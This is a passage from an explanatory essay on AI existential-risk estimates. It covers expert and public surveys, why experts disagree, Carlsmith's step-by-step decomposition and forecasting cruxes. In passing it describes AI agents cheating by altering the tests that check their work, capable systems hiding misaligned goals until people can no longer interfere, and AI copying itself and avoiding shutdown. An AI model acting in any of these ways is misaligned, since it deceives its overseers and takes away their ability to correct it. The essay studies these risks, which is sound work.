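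Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median listener gave extinction or disempowerment a 40–60% chance before the talk and 60–80% afterwards. They asked nearly the same question as the general ESPAI one, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability bands, only two of which were below 20%.

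About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Anyone who attends a talk with that title is likely to be worried already, so the result is poor evidence of what the public thinks, let alone of how hard alignment is. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. An hour's discussion with a persuasive speaker can apparently change a newcomer's estimate a lot.

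| Who answered | Estimated chance of | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| College graduates, as a percentage | extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" | extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
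| Harvard audience, before the talk | extinction or disempowerment, with AI companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | extinction or disempowerment from AI | 10% |

The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), in which Kauk asked language models the general ESPAI question. Nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing. A person who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on the risk will therefore get an answer that doesn't show how widely experts disagree.

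### Reasons for confidence on each side

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the danger overblown. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as 0%, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a statement that put it below 1%. The difference matters because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. That comparison holds only if the early failures are small enough to learn from.

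The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives a different reason in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. Today's systems pursue objectives that people supply, and he can't see what objective would have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares the task to building a living cell, where chemists can make many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. This is an argument that dangerous AI is not coming soon. It gives no reason to think such AI would be easy to align if he is wrong about that.

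Many other sceptics also base their view on AGI being far away. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Anyone who is unworried for that reason should become more worried when the expected date moves earlier.

Researchers who find current methods promising base their case on existing systems. Language models learn from human writing, so they may understand what people want much better than the literal-minded machine in Russell's summary. Greg Kestin, a physicist who moderated the Harvard event, raised this point with Soares. It is a serious argument, because a model that understands an unstated wish avoids one version of the Midas problem. But a model could understand what people want and still not act on it when nobody is watching.

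Those who expect failure focus on that difference. As Jha and colleagues describe the argument, training may give an AI goals that differ from the ones its developers specified. A capable enough system would have reason to hide those goals until people could no longer interfere, so its good behaviour before then would prove little about its goals. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the probability of doom as almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Soares, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton.

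Some warnings are more about how companies behave than about how hard alignment is. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Coxon could be right even if alignment is only moderately hard, because a company in a hurry can fail at a problem it would have solved with more patience.

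The most extreme estimates on both sides depend on one argument being almost certainly right. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that AI will remain a tool without goals of its own, and gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. By a formula from Ord and colleagues, her overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% figure. Similarly, someone who is 80% sure that AIs will hide their goals, and 99% sure of disaster if they do, can't be 99% sure of disaster overall unless it is about as likely if they don't.

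### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed experts to find out what divides them. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew various technical terms. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

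People in the first cluster knew less about safety research. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who did not know it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

The evidence that people dismiss AI risks because they don't know the arguments for them is weak. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who find the worry convincing are more likely to read about it or take jobs in AI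 safety. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, but this alone doesn't show that knowing less about it causes concern.

Field also gave each person one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions barely changed, and Field couldn't show that any text had an effect. However, five minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage.

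Longer arguments have had little more effect. In the XPT, superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller, more intensive exchange between 22 people who disagreed strongly, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much. Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk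 debates*, is the journal version of the study.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. But the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave it 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would happen, which a survey with questions only about 2100 would miss.

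Such exchanges can still be useful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), scholars who had completed an adversarial collaboration more often reported a better understanding of the problem than a clear winner. The sample did not include scholars whose collaborations collapsed, so the overall record is probably worse.

One result from the XPT seems to favour the sceptics. Participants also predicted what other people would answer, and the most accurate predictors gave lower odds of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among the experts, the best fifth gave 1.1% and the worst fifth 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the accurate predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But the same pattern could also arise if people assume that others think as they do. The median expert said only 6%, so an estimate can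 be many percentage points above the typical one but not many below it, and the worst predictors would be people with high estimates.

### Splitting the claim into parts

Since a single probability of catastrophe mixes so many judgements, a reader should ask for them separately. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). These were his first estimates for the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

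| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

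The product is about 5%. Only the third step is about the difficulty of alignment, and Carlsmith gave it 40%. A newspaper that reported the 5% as his estimate of that difficulty would have given a figure one-eighth of his. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the third step to 80% would raise the total to about 10%, but so would other changes that have nothing to do with alignment.

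Carlsmith warns that a long list of steps can make the total probability too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, while six at 90% each multiply to 53%. Using very few steps has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He also treats his own total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six steps were false.

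Only the person who made an overall risk estimate can say how it splits into parts, because many different sets of numbers would give the same total. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four parts and chooses numbers for each that reproduce well-known people's totals, but it describes these numbers as rough guesses.

### Predictions that events can settle soon

An estimate of how hard alignment is becomes easier to judge when it implies a prediction about the next year or two. One ESPAI question was whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. According to Grace and colleagues, 26% of respondents called this very unlikely (below 10%), 35% called it unlikely (10–40%), and 20% gave it more than 60%. These forecasts can be checked soon, though someone will have to decide what counts as a true reason.

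A better question would be how often AI agents cheat. An agent that has to repair a program, for example, can cheat by altering the test that checks its work, and researchers can count how often this happens. Before a new model comes out, people on both sides could state a probability that it will cheat on fewer than 1% of a fixed set of tasks. The question should specify the tasks, the model and the date, and include some tasks the developer has never seen, because companies can train a model to pass a public test.

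A good question is one on which the two sides expect different results. Suppose a reader thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They give the cheating rate an 80% chance of falling if alignment is easy, and a 60% chance if it is hard, since training may remove only the visible cheating. If the rate falls, their probability of "hard" drops only from 50% to 43%; if the rate doesn't fall, it rises to 67%. It would be more informative to ask how much models cheat on two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. People who think that models hide their aims should expect more cheating in the second version, and a gap that grows as models improve.

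The Forecasting Research Institute scored its crux questions by how far the answers would move someone's estimate. *adversarial collab*, its notes on the data, gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate would stay at 3% if it happened, so the question is useless for judging her view. Someone else might start at 20%, consider a "yes" 25% likely, andire to 35% if it came. To be consistent, he would have to drop to 15% on a "no". His estimate would then move by an average of 7.5 percentage points, so the answer is worth waiting for.

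Past predictions should be judged the same way. The warning that AI would take instructions too literally looks partly wrong, because language models usually work out what a vague request means. Superforecasters, who gave the lowest risk estimates, also gave the lowest odds to the progress AI later made in mathematics. Sceptics who were confident because they expected slow progress now have less reason to be. Neither result settles whether a very capable system would hide its goals.

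We can't yet use people's accuracy on other subjects to judge their estimates of how hard alignment is, because participants' short-range accuracy in the XPT had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again once the questions for 2030 have answers, to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

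### Whether success carries over to stronger models

All short-term tests face a serious objection. Today's models can't take over, so a model that would try if it could may behave just like one that wouldn't. People can also still check most of what today's models do, so a method that depends on human checking could work well for years and then fail when the work becomes too hard for people to judge.

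How serious this is depends partly on how fast AI improves. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, engineers can repair a method when it begins to fail. After a sudden jump, they may learn very little about the new model from tests on the previous one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI would go from assisting programmers to developing AI by itself, but not on what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

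The objection goes too far if it means that good behaviour never counts as evidence because the real danger always lies with the next model. No result could then show that alignment is easier than the pessimists think. A fairer test is whether a method keeps working over several generations of models. Someone who expects it to break down should say roughly when they expect the first signs, such as supervisors missing more of the faults researchers plant in a model's work. Steady results over five generations would be good evidence about the sixth and weaker evidence about a system far beyond it.

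### A range of difficulty levels

Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, a forecaster can spread probability over several levels of difficulty, as with dates. Here is a hypothetical example:

| How hard alignment is | Probability | Chance of failure with present effort | Chance of failure with much more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training is enough | 35% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Present methods work if companies test carefully and fix what they find | 35% | 10% | 3% |
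| It needs methods that nobody has yet | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| No method will be ready in time | 10% | 95% | 95% |

Weighting each level's chance of failure by the level's probability gives a total chance of failure of 23% with present effort and 17% with much more. A second forecaster might give 77% to the easiest level, 23% to the hardest and nothing to the two in between. Her total is also 23% with present effort, but much more effort lowers it only to 22%. The two forecasters would give the same answer in a survey, but they should disagree about whether to pay for more safety research.

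The levels also clarify how new evidence should change an estimate. Several generations of models that behave well even in disguised tests would be a reason to move probability towards the two easier levels. They would do little to show how to divide the remaining probability between a problem that needs new methods and one that nobody will solve in time.
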